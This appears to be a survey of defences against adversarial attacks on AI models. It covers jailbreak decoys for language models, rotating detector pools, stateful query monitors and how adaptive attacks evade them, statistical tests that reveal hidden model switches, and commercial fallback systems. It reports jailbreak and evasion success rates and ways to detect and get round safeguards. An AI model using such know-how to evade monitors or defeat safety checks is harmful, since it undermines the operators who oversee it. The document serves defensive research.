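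| Attack program | Without ProAct | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34% | 1% |
| TAP | 42% | 4% |
| DAGR | 78% | 21% |
| X-Teaming | 85% | 42% |

The newest model in the test, GPT-5-mini, refused more reliably than the others. The average attack success rate fell from 19 to 8 per cent against GPT-5-mini and from 86 to 25 per cent against the weakest model. ProAct cannot help when the model answers a harmful request at once, because there is no refusal to replace.

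Decoys can add to other defences. When a filter on GPT-4.1-mini's outputs also triggered decoys, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 8–26 per cent, depending on the collection, to 0–2 per cent. The combination was much less effective against DAGR, whose success rate fell from 44–49 per cent to 30–41 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues examined PAIR attacks that eventually got past an input filter, to show that attack programs learn from refusals. Twelve per cent succeeded at the first step, 36 per cent by the third, 80 per cent by the fourth and all by the fifth. The final figure is uninformative because the sample contained only successful attacks. The jump from the third step to the fourth suggests learning, because repeated attempts of equal quality would produce the most successes at the first step.

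The experiment favours the defence because ProAct improved its decoys using the same judge as the attacker, GPT-4.1-mini. In a separate check on 100 decoys, GPT-5 rated them 4.5 out of 5 for compliance on average, against 4.8 from GPT-4.1-mini, so a different judge from the same company was also easy to fool.

Zhao and colleagues say they took success rates from the attack programs' own reports, but those programs would count a convincing decoy as a success. The researchers must have used some further step to separate decoys from real answers, but they do not explain it.

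In about 69 per cent of the successful defences on one collection, the attack stopped early because of a decoy. An attacker who expects decoys can keep going. Coded strings are easy to check, since a program can decode most of them in a fraction of a second, and decoding reveals that they contain no instructions. In Soosahabi and Namsani's terms, such an attacker has an almost unlimited verification budget.

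*HoneyTrap* works on whole conversations. One component writes evasive replies, another delays and answers vaguely, a third records the attacker's methods, and a fourth coordinates the others. The replies become more deceptive as suspicion grows. In one example, the estimated probability of malice rises from 9 to 55 per cent over three turns, although no single message is openly harmful.

The researchers tested it on 100 attack conversations of 3 to 10 turns and compared it with four defences that add safety instructions or other protective text to the prompt. A conversation counted as a successful attack if a panel of AI judges considered at least one reply clearly harmful. These totals combine the published results for the seven kinds of attack.

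| Model | Successful attacks with HoneyTrap | With the best other defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 25 |

HoneyTrap was clearly better on Llama and Gemini, but gaps of two or three conversations in 100 could easily be due to chance. The paper claims reductions of 44 and 52 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the averages it uses do not match its detailed results. All four models are old by 2026 standards.

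The paper reports that HoneyTrap misled attackers in 53 to 67 per cent of conversations, meaning that the judges rated at least one reply as misleading in that share of conversations. This does not show that anyone reading the reply would have believed it or given up.

### The honest user who gets a decoy

Neither experiment measures how decoys affect honest users. Zhao and colleagues found that ProAct left scores unchanged on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions such as word limits. Models rarely refuse such requests, so the test would hardly ever trigger a decoy. *HoneyTrap* reports helpfulness scores of 7.1 to 8.4 out of 10 on 100 ordinary conversations, but gives no scores for the same models without the defence. The conversations covered subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, where false positives are least likely.

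The difficult cases are legitimate requests that resemble attacks. *HoneyTrap* gives a request for an article about a politician's substance abuse as an example of an ordinary query, but in its main example of an attack, the attacker works towards a defamatory article on the same subject. A reporter mistaken for an attacker would get vague advice that looks professional, and might spend an afternoon trying to use it.

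ProAct would do a different kind of harm, by replacing clear refusals with decoys. It acts only where the model has already refused, so it does not increase the number of refusals. If an overcautious model refused a nurse's question about dangerous doses of a common medicine, she would receive a string of symbols and an assurance that it contained the answer. She would probably realise that something was wrong sooner than the reporter would. Decoys could also lead honest safety testers to report a failure that never happened.

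ProAct resumes normal answers at the next request the model does not refuse, and it leaves no mark on the account. HoneyTrap is also meant to answer harmless questions directly, but it judges each message in light of the conversation so far, so a reporter who has already aroused suspicion may have trouble getting a straight answer to the next question. The HoneyTrap paper gives no rule for clearing that suspicion, and the reporter has no reason to start a new conversation because they have seen no refusal.

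## Tests by independent researchers

Other researchers have since tested some of the rotating pools and altered answers with attackers who adjust to the defence.

Rashid and Such were the first to compare several rotating pools. Using malware detectors, they tested DeepMTD, Morphence, MTDeep and StratDef. They had designed StratDef themselves, so the study is an independent test of only the other three.

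### Four pools against disguised malware

The attackers tried to disguise malicious programs so that the detector would label them harmless. The programs came from two Android collections, DREBIN and AndroZoo, and one Windows collection, SLEIPNIR, with about 230 test programs from each. For comparison, Rashid and Such also tested majority voting, veto voting (in which an alarm from any one model is enough) and a single network with adversarial training.

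The less informed attacker saw only the detector's verdicts, while the better informed one also had the detector's training data. Neither knew the target was a moving defence. Both used substitute models to prepare disguises and, separately, ran query attacks. The table gives average evasion rates, with the highest rate in brackets.

| Attacker's knowledge and method | DREBIN | AndroZoo | SLEIPNIR |
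|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, substitute models | 56% (96%) | 50% (96%) | 13% (42%) |
| Verdicts only, query attack | 72% (99%) | 90% (100%) | 69% (91%) |
| Training data, query attack | 85% (99%) | 80% (100%) | 91% (94%) |

The Windows programs were harder to disguise because the test rules let attackers add features but not remove them. This restriction protected the detectors against attacks using substitute models, but not against query attacks. The better informed attacker's success rate on Windows averaged 91 per cent across the seven defences and peaked at 94, so none of them can have done well. Evading most defences took only modest effort, on average fewer than 100 queries on Android and fewer than 150 on Windows.

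Having the training data helped less than one might expect. On AndroZoo, the average for query attacks was lower with it than without it. Substitute models trained on the detector's verdicts sometimes worked better than those trained on its training data, perhaps because they copied the detector's behaviour, including its mistakes.

Two features of the study make the rates look higher than an attacker might achieve in practice. For substitute models, the evasion rate counts only disguises that had already fooled the substitutes, so the 96 per cent figure is not the share of all the malware that got through. Rashid and Such also altered lists of features rather than the programs themselves. They allowed only changes that should keep the malware working, but did not check this by running any altered programs.

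### Pools that hardly moved

DeepMTD and MTDeep did badly throughout, mainly because they behaved almost like fixed models. DeepMTD makes new models only when the system is idle, and it showed little sign of doing so during the tests. MTDeep's optimiser selected one of its five neural networks to use all the time. This is the best strategy in the game-theoretic model behind MTDeep when the same attacks work on every network, so the result is better evidence of how similar the five networks were than of how well random choice works.

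Morphence and StratDef did better. The less informed attacker, using substitute models, evaded Morphence about 1 per cent of the time on Windows and StratDef less than 1 per cent of the time on AndroZoo. A query attack by the same attacker evaded StratDef on about 20 per cent of DREBIN programs, compared with the average of 72 per cent. But query attacks evaded both defences much more often in other tests, especially when the attacker had the training data. Morphence had four student models in these tests, compared with ten in its designers' main experiments, so a larger pool might have done somewhat better.

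Rashid and Such then sent each successful disguise to the same detector 100 times. Every attempt succeeded against DeepMTD, MTDeep and Morphence. This is unsurprising for Morphence, because 100 attempts use only a tenth of its query budget and would usually all reach the same pool. Disguises that the less informed attacker prepared on substitute models worked against StratDef 95 per cent of the time on DREBIN, 65 per cent on AndroZoo and 53 per cent on SLEIPNIR.

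Rashid and Such also found that an outsider could estimate the query budget. When they repeated one input thousands of times, Morphence's verdict changed after about 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 8,000 queries. Not every new pool changed the verdict, because most pools give the same verdict on most inputs. They concluded that the budget was at most about 1,000, which was the true setting. They tested a single copy of Morphence with no other customers, whose queries would make the count harder to interpret.

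Veto voting was among the hardest defences to evade, but it produced far more false positives than most. A veto system flags a program if any one of its models does, so if five models each wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless programs, and their mistakes are independent, the system wrongly flags almost 10 per cent. Morphence also had a comparatively high false positive rate, while StratDef had a better balance between catching malware and leaving harmless programs alone.

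Rashid and Such make five recommendations:

- Avoid defences that rarely change their predictions in practice.
- Build the pool from different families of model, such as decision trees and support vector machines as well as neural networks.
- Do not let users' activity alone determine when the models change.
- Assume that attackers will discover settings such as the query budget.
- Add a way to recognise an attack in progress, such as a memory of past queries, so that the defence can react.

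The first recommendation rests partly on the idea that a disguise is less useful if it works only some of the time. This is true for an attacker with one attempt, but it matters less for one who can try repeatedly. A disguise with a 53 per cent chance of fooling StratDef each time will succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 90 per cent of the time.

### When the attacker can try again

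*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can defeat a randomised classifier by sending the same altered image repeatedly. The paper calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If the classifier labels the image correctly with probability *p*, it does so *N* times in a row with probability *p*ᴺ. At *p* = 0.9, an attacker who sends the image ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong label. A fixed classifier gives the same answer every time, so resending an image that has failed does not help the attacker.

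Retries reverse the result of the earlier game with two image classifiers. Attack *a* fools A on 90 per cent of inputs and B on 20 per cent, so a single attempt against an even mixture succeeds 55 per cent of the time. If the attacker can keep resending an image that fools either model, the image will eventually reach that model. Attack *a* then succeeds on at least 90 per cent of inputs, and on more if some images fool only B. Always using B would limit the attacker to 80 per cent. The mixture is worse than that after three attempts, when attack *a* succeeds on at least 81 per cent of inputs.

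Lucas and colleagues tested the effect on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. They compared the usual version, which draws new noise for every request, with one that always uses the same noise. As the number of attempts rose, the usual version became less accurate than the fixed one, even with a vote among 100 copies. Voting made the answer more consistent between attempts, but it could still vary.

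They also argue that randomness contributes little to robustness even against a single carefully designed attack. In two of the three defences they examined, fixing the noise made hardly any difference. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, which should also remove the attacker's alterations. Its accuracy under attack was 88 per cent with new noise each time but only 67 per cent with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83 per cent, and three were enough to match the original accuracy.

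Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's strength comes from removing the noise. But the remaining 21 points depended on variation, and a system that alternates between three patterns is a small rotating pool. It would do as well as the random version against a single attempt, while an attacker who sent the same image three times would face all three patterns.

The Nag Factor matters only if one success is enough and retrying is easy. Both are usually true for someone uploading a forbidden photograph. A service can remove much of the advantage of retrying by blocking the account after a failed attempt or recognising the repeated image.

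### A gain that disappeared under a better test

Theory seems to favour random choice. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove that a randomised classifier can outperform any fixed one in their game-theoretic model. The randomised classifier they built kept 55 per cent accuracy on small photographs under attack, compared with 42 per cent for ordinary adversarial training. They measure accuracy over one attempt per image, so the Nag Factor does not contradict the proof.

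Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found a different problem with the experiment. They tested pools of two models, trained by Pinot and colleagues' method, on five network designs. The pools were about 15 percentage points more accurate than a single network with adversarial training under the attack that Pinot and colleagues had used, but less accurate under an attack designed for random pools.

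The original attack failed because it targeted the average of the two models, which the pool never runs. For example, suppose an image fools one model if moved 0.9 units north and the other if moved 0.9 units east, and the attacker can move it at most 1 unit. Moving it north or east fools one model, and therefore the pool half the time. An attack on the average moves the image north-east, which takes it only 0.7 units in each direction and fools neither model. The test would then record the image as safe. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that this can happen with simple linear classifiers, and their experiments show a similar effect in neural networks.

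The models in this example have different weaknesses, which is what designers of rotating pools want. This diversity can make a pool look stronger than it is, because it misleads testers as well as attackers. Diversity can still be useful, and *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows when random pools can be effective and proposes a method for training them.

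### Defences that remember past queries

A service that kept a memory of past queries, as Rashid and Such recommend, could recognise retries and query attacks. *Blacklight* (2020) describes one of the best-known systems of this kind, which reduces each image to a set of short codes, called fingerprints, calculated from groups of pixels. Slightly different versions of an image share many fingerprints, so Blacklight rejects a query when enough of its fingerprints match those of an earlier one.

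Blacklight compares queries from all accounts, so opening more accounts does not help the attacker. It clears its memory about once a day, but its designers calculated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack. They reported that it often detected attacks after a handful of queries and withstood a variety of attackers who knew about it.

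In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues tested Blacklight and three similar systems. Blacklight stopped all six standard query attacks in their test. When the researchers let the attacks adapt to its rejections, success rates rose to between 38 and 100 per cent, depending on the attack and the images. On every set of images, at least one adapted attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time or more. The other three systems did no better.

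The adapted attacks succeeded because an attacker who sees which queries the system accepts and rejects can learn how similar two queries may be, and then stay just below that limit. The defence did slow the attacks down. On small photographs, one of them needed about 1,540 queries instead of 900. But commercial services charge about $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so the extra cost ranged from less than a dollar to about $18 per image.

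When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold, false positives rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent on about a million small images, and every attack still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time. Attacks on a combination of Blacklight and another system, PIHA, succeeded 63 to 95 per cent of the time, because the attacker could treat the two as a single defence and learn from its rejections in the same way.

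One of the four systems bans accounts instead of rejecting queries. Attackers got past it at least 98 per cent of the time by using 2 to 21 accounts, so a ban helps only if new accounts are hard to obtain. The problem also extends beyond images. Blacklight reduced the success of an attack on a text classifier from 100 per cent to zero, but an early adaptive version of the attack, which had to alter a fifth of the words, succeeded 78 per cent of the time.

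All these systems respond in ways an attacker can see. A service that secretly switched to another model would give less obvious feedback, which might make the attacker's task harder. Feng and colleagues considered a related idea, answering suspicious queries with random labels or noisy scores. They expect that an attacker could still recognise such answers by comparing many of them, but they did not test this. Random labels may also give the attacker the wrong label they want without their having to change the image. Sibling models, as in the Baidu patent, avoid this problem because they are meant to keep the label the same.

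### Designers reply

Later designs look for patterns that an attacker cannot easily avoid while still making progress. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) link each query to the most similar earlier ones and examine the resulting network. Ordinary customers' queries are mostly unconnected, while an attacker's form a growing tree, even if no two are similar enough to trigger a rule like Blacklight's.

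In their tests on four sets of images, Feng and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded 78 per cent of the time against Blacklight, 88 per cent against PIHA and only 4 per cent against the new system. Its false positive rate was 0.04 per cent. Its worst results were against two attacks on small photographs, which succeeded 18 and 20 per cent of the time and sometimes finished within ten queries. The system needs about 20 queries to recognise an attack, so an operator who used it to trigger a switch would already have given the attacker about 20 normal answers.

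Li and colleagues also clear the stored queries every 24 hours to save memory, and acknowledge that this might let a slow attack escape detection. For a service that switches models, the daily reset would work like a restoration rule that the attacker knows in advance.

*AdvQDet* (2024) uses a model trained to recognise similar images. Its designers report that, in their test, it detected all six adaptive attacks after an average of three queries, and that none succeeded.

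*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) adds to the evidence against Blacklight. It presents an attack that Blacklight, at its official settings, never detected. The attack varies its queries enough that their fingerprints do not match.

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested how often Blacklight would flag honest users by giving it sequences of 50 harmless but similar images. It flagged 96 to 100 per cent of sequences from fixed cameras, and 76 to 97 per cent of those made by adding slight noise to one picture. Feng and colleagues had measured a false positive rate of only 0.2 per cent at the default setting, but they used a general collection of pictures. The same defence could therefore suit a photo-sharing site but be useless for a security company with fixed cameras.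 When Lee and colleagues adjusted Blacklight to stop flagging the harmless sequences, it caught only 41 to 53 per cent of attacks.

Lee and colleagues' own system adds a second check, which tests whether the model's confidence in the original label follows a pattern over time. In a query attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to be related. Successive pictures from a camera do not depend on the model's answers, so Lee and colleagues expect the pictures' scores to vary independently. The system flagged every attack and none of the harmless sequences in this test. In mixed traffic with larger photographs, its false positive rate averaged 6 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for Blacklight. Even 6 per cent is too high for a service on which attacks are rare.

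No adaptive attack produced a successful image within 50,000 queries, although similar attacks on an undefended model needed only about 20,000 to 35,000. Lee and colleagues used only 20 images from each of two collections. They say the attacks could fool the model by adding a lot of noise, but they count this as a failure because the changes would no longer be subtle. Visible noise may not matter to an attacker who only needs to get a forbidden picture past a filter.

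### How much an adaptive test proves

These replies are more convincing than tests that ignore the attacker's ability to adapt. But all three used the attack strategy that Feng and colleagues had published in 2023 against older systems. Surviving that strategy shows that a new design has fixed a known weakness. It is weaker evidence that the design would withstand an attacker who studies it and looks for a different weakness. Blacklight's designers had also tested their defence against attackers who knew about it, three years before Feng and colleagues found a better attack.

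The same thing has happened with many other defences. Dbouk and Shanbhag recount how another research team got past thirteen published defences in 2020 by tailoring its attacks to each one, although most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly warns that tests without adaptive attackers can overestimate the security of safeguards for language models.

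One successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, but a defence that survives testing has resisted only the attacks testers tried. Outside testers can be biased too, because breaking a defence makes a better paper than confirming it, and some testers are promoting a rival defence. Their results are still easier to check, since anyone can repeat a published attack.

Fu and colleagues' tests of altered confidence scores show why it helps to compare defences by their worst result. Reflected scores did best against the ordinary attack but poorly once the attacker alternated direction. On one network, their accuracy fell to 22 per cent at worst, while a simpler defence, which adds random noise to every image, kept at least 53 per cent against every attack. The noise also made the model mislabel about 4 per cent of ordinary images that it had previously labelled correctly. Fu and colleagues'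 own defence had the highest worst result, 61 per cent, and changed no labels, but the team chose the attacks itself.

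## Measurements from outside: can a switch be noticed?

Feng and colleagues expected attackers to recognise secretly altered answers by comparing many of them. Many customers of language models buy access through resellers, who can save money by secretly answering from a cheaper model than the one they advertise, and customers have developed such comparisons to detect this. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey in which about 46 per cent of unofficial endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) failed an identity check. A hidden defensive switch looks much the same from outside, so tests for this kind of fraud also show how well an operator could conceal a switch.

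### Comparing two sets of answers

One answer rarely identifies a model, but the proportions among many answers can. Suppose that the normal model, asked to pick a colour, says "blue" 70 per cent of the time, and the fallback model says it 50 per cent of the time. A tester collects 90 answers from a trusted copy of the normal model and 90 from the service, and reports a switch if the two shares of "blue" differ by more than about 14 percentage points. If the service has not switched, a gap that large occurs only 5 per cent of the time (the false positive rate). If it has switched, the expected gap is 20 points, and the test detects the switch about 80 per cent of the time (its power).

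For any two shares *p* and *q*, the number of answers needed from each source at these error rates is roughly

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)².

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied the same reasoning to whole passages of text. They had a reference model and a service continue 25 extracts from Wikipedia, about ten times each, and counted how often two continuations matched at the same position. If matches are more common within each source than between the two, the sources probably differ. The test's median power was 77 per cent against changes such as quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save money. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. A flag means only that an endpoint's answers differ statistically from the reference model's, which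 can happen without a change of model.

By 2026, such tests had become much cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a service to choose from short lists of items such as letters, numbers or colours. They collect 50 answers to each of five prompts and compare these with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from the genuine model. They then combine the five comparisons, giving most weight to the prompts that show the clearest differences. In a cost analysis of four current models, a check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents and was correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time.

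That average is a poor measure of false alarms, because 15 of the 16 cases for each model were real substitutions. The test could wrongly flag an honest service 8 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent, and still average 99.5 per cent.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a check that needs only about a hundred one-token answers. The paper tested 165 models and reported an equal error rate, the rate at which false alarms and misses are equally common, of below 11 per cent.

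Changing a model's instructions can also set off these tests. When Miao and colleagues gave DeepSeek Flash new instructions, such as to answer in lower case or in a particular data format, their test flagged it at least 99 per cent of the time. This is a nuisance for someone auditing a reseller, but it also means an attacker could notice a defence like FlexLLM, even though the model stays the same.

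### Watching one service over time

A tester without a trusted copy of the model can compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does this with prompts for which two possible first words are almost tied. At temperature zero, the model should always choose its top-ranked word. It does on most prompts, but on the tied ones, small irregularities in the computation can make it choose either word. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, after which the model chooses the same word every time.

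The researchers find these prompts, which they call border inputs, by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that get different answers. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each. If the two tied words are equally likely, an unchanged model has a one-in-four chance of giving the same word all three times for any one prompt, and about a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so for all five.

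Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. In laboratory tests, a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one 90 per cent of the time, and 87 per cent of the time when the only change was one step of further training. An operator who applied the Baidu patent's idea to a language model, using successive checkpoints as siblings, therefore could not assume that the siblings would be too similar to tell apart.

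Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One host confirmed in its public changelog that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one. The researchers counted only changes with at least four steady days on either side, so their results do not show how often services switch for a few hours.

An attacker can also use these checks to detect restoration. After a switch, they can repeat the 15 short requests until the old ties reappear, which suggests that the normal model is back. Random dwell times do not prevent this. However, the method works best when the user can set the temperature, and Chauvin and colleagues found no border inputs for about a fifth of the 131 endpoints they searched. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that avoids this search by using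 the same prompts on every service.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A test with a 5 per cent false positive rate, run every hour, would raise about 438 alarms a year on a service that never changed. Requiring a second positive result would reduce this to about 22, if the errors were independent.

### When the service switches only some requests

Detection becomes harder when the normal model still answers most requests. If the fallback answers one request in ten, the share of "blue" answers falls only from 70 to 68 per cent, and the tester needs about 8,400 answers from each source. The table compares this with a giveaway answer, which the fallback gives half the time and the normal model never gives. Both columns assume that the service switches randomly chosen requests and the tester wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing.

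| Share of requests switched | Answers needed from each source, using "blue" | Answers needed from the service, using a giveaway |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 3 |
| 50% | 350 | 6 |
| 10% | 8,400 | 32 |
| 1% | 830,000 | 322 |

Halving the share of switched answers roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to notice the switch if the models differ only in how often they say "blue", but only doubles it if there is a giveaway. Zhang and colleagues proved this general pattern and found that pairs of commercial models often come close to the giveaway case. They asked 17 models for short random strings and simulated partial switches by mixing the models' answers. In a typical pair, switches of 40, 20, 10 and 5 per cent took about 8, 16, 32 and 64 requests respectively to notice.

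A stricter version of their test used 80 requests and detected a 30 per cent switch 85 per cent of the time, with false positives in 1.7 per cent of checks. These figures exclude a fifth of the pairs, which were too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related. Honest services can also differ. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers of the same open model, their test distinguished 14 of 15 pairs.

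Closely related models are a problem for other tests too. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from quantised copies. When a copy supplied 20 per cent of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) can detect smaller shares using ordinary prompts. The researchers run the advertised model on their own computer and calculate how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's settings tend to shift this measure for all the replies together, so the researchers first adjust for the shift. They then count the replies that remain far more surprising than expected.

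With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents in provider charges, the method detected a 10 per cent switch at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, and the method missed every such switch. On 26 honest endpoints, the false positive rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. But the method requires the advertised model's parameters, which outsiders do not have for most leading commercial models.

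### The missing reference

A defence that acts on suspicion switches or alters the model only for requests that look like attacks. A request to pick a colour should not trigger a jailbreak classifier, so the normal model will answer it, and the service will pass the test however often the tester repeats it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers, warns that a pass applies only to the samples tested and does not certify honest service.

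The tester could send requests that do trigger the defence, but would then need to know how the normal model answers them. If a chemist asks about a hazardous reaction 50 times and gets 50 vague replies, a defence may have replaced the real answers, or the normal model may always be vague on this subject. Asking again would trigger any such defence again, so more replies from the same service cannot show which explanation is true.

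Sometimes the tester can get a reference elsewhere. If the model's parameters are public, they can run it themselves. They may also have answers from before the operator introduced the defence, or find another company that sells the same model without it. Rashid and Such used earlier answers as the reference when they estimated Morphence's query budget, because each new pool affected every request.

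Whether a client can notice a switch depends just as much on its scope. If the operator moves a whole account to the fallback model, even a request to pick a colour will get the fallback's answer, which the client can compare with the answer from a second account that hasn't been switched. The marked clients in the Baidu patent could discover their status this way, but the test wouldn't work for clients whose queries the service sorted one by one.

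A switch that applies to only one conversation is harder to test for. The tester can ask for a colour in the middle of a suspicious conversation, but the earlier messages may influence the model's choice. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, adding a long neutral passage made the test flag an unchanged GPT-6 Sol every time. A fair comparison would need an unswitched conversation with the same earlier messages, but those messages would probably trigger the defence again.

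### Response time

Timing can provide evidence of a switch when the text does not. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded the size and timing of encrypted data packets from ten language models. A classifier using only these patterns identified, with 97.7 per cent accuracy, which model had answered a given prompt. The study was about eavesdroppers, but a customer can observe the same patterns.

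The researchers ran all ten models on one server of their own, so the figure is probably too high for a commercial service, where traffic and hardware vary. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the strength of a different timing leak depended on model size, prompt length, system load and processor type. But commercial services do leak some information through timing. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), researchers could usually tell which of two prompts someone had sent to an OpenAI model.

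A defence may also add its own delay. ProAct, for example, has to write and check a decoy, which should take longer than sending a refusal. An attacker could compare the response time with that for an innocent request of similar length, although a normal model may also take longer over a difficult question. The operator could hide the difference by making all answers take equally long, but this would slow the service for everyone.

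### The same test for customers and attackers

Honest customers and attackers can run these tests for the same price. A customer who discovers a switch can discard unreliable results. Such checks also help people who rely on published safety tests. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one customers use.

An attacker who sees the same result can stop, change accounts or wait for the normal model to return. The attacker may also be able to identify the fallback. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, 25 requests were enough to pick the right substitute from 15 candidates 98 per cent of the time. If the fallback is available elsewhere, the attacker can then study it there without alerting the operator.

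Attackers have more reason than honest customers to run the tests, because they expect a defence, and those with several accounts already have a source of reference answers. Most honest customers will not test a service until something seems wrong, and even then they may find the fault hard to identify. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A hidden switch could therefore mislead honest users for longer than it misleads the attackers it is meant for.

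An operator could try to keep a switch secret by recognising test prompts and sending them to the normal model, as Cai and colleagues expect dishonest providers to do. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which a weaker model learned to imitate the answers that testers look for, so an operator could also train the fallback model to pass. Either method might fool an attacker, but it would also defeat honest audits and leave customers unable to distinguish the defence from fraud. Announcing the switch avoids this problem but also alerts the attacker.

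## Commercial systems that fall back to a weaker model

OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude) both introduced fallback models in 2026 and now tell users about most switches. Their newest models had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that misuse could do serious damage. But a model that refused all security work would be useless to defenders, who ask many of the same questions as attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to break into it.

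### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming assistant, Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges how dangerous it is. If the risk is high, Codex may switch to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. OpenAI also counts strikes against the account.

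According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, affected users can regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that verifies users' identities. An attacker cannot meet this condition by behaving well for a few hours, as they could if restoration depended on a quiet period. However, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide for developers, says users can also wait until the restriction lifts. OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with request-level checks so that fewer people would need to verify their identities.

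When OpenAI wrote its instructions, only a test version of the command-line program notified users of the switch, and other versions were due to do so within days. On 12 February a subscriber complained in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The outside measurements in the previous section also suggest that response time and style can reveal a switch.

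OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. The model caught 78 per cent of the dangerous prompts and 89 per cent of the dangerous answers, but 63 per cent of the prompts and 76 per cent of the answers it flagged were false positives. OpenAI accepted this because it preferred false alarms to missed attacks. These figures are of little use for predicting results on ordinary traffic, which contains fewer borderline cases but also so few attacks that most flags could still be false.

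OpenAI also paid for 1,375 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many requests. The testers submitted 21 techniques, of which six worked on all six test requests and 14 worked on at least four. The UK AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. Within 200 attempts per request, it obtained a prohibited answer to 78 per cent of the requests in a set that OpenAI supplied. Soosahabi and Namsani describe this weakness of blocking. In these tests, the monitor blocked requests instead of switching models, and nobody had banned the testers' accounts.

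### Suspension instead of a switch

Other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products through its API, a programming interface. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, explains that OpenAI may respond to suspicious activity on the API by temporarily revoking access to the model, after which requests return an error. The suspension lasts seven days unless the customer successfully appeals sooner.

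If a company attaches a unique identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may suspend a single user, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation, so one malicious user of a small company's product could deprive all the others of the model for a week. Identifiers prevent this but make it easier for a suspended user to come back under a new name. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which sets out the rules for suspicious biology requests, tells companies to stop blocked users from opening another account. In biology cases, OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a user flagged by mistake cannot regain access under that identifier.

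With a fixed period of seven days, an attacker also knows when to return. OpenAI tried a less predictable rule when it previewed GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a classifier reads the internal activations of Sol and Terra as they generate text. It can pause a suspicious answer while a separate reasoning model decides whether to release it. Under the rules on OpenAI's help page for the preview, if an account sent many risky requests in a short time, the extra checks could extend to all its requests, including those unrelated to security or biology.

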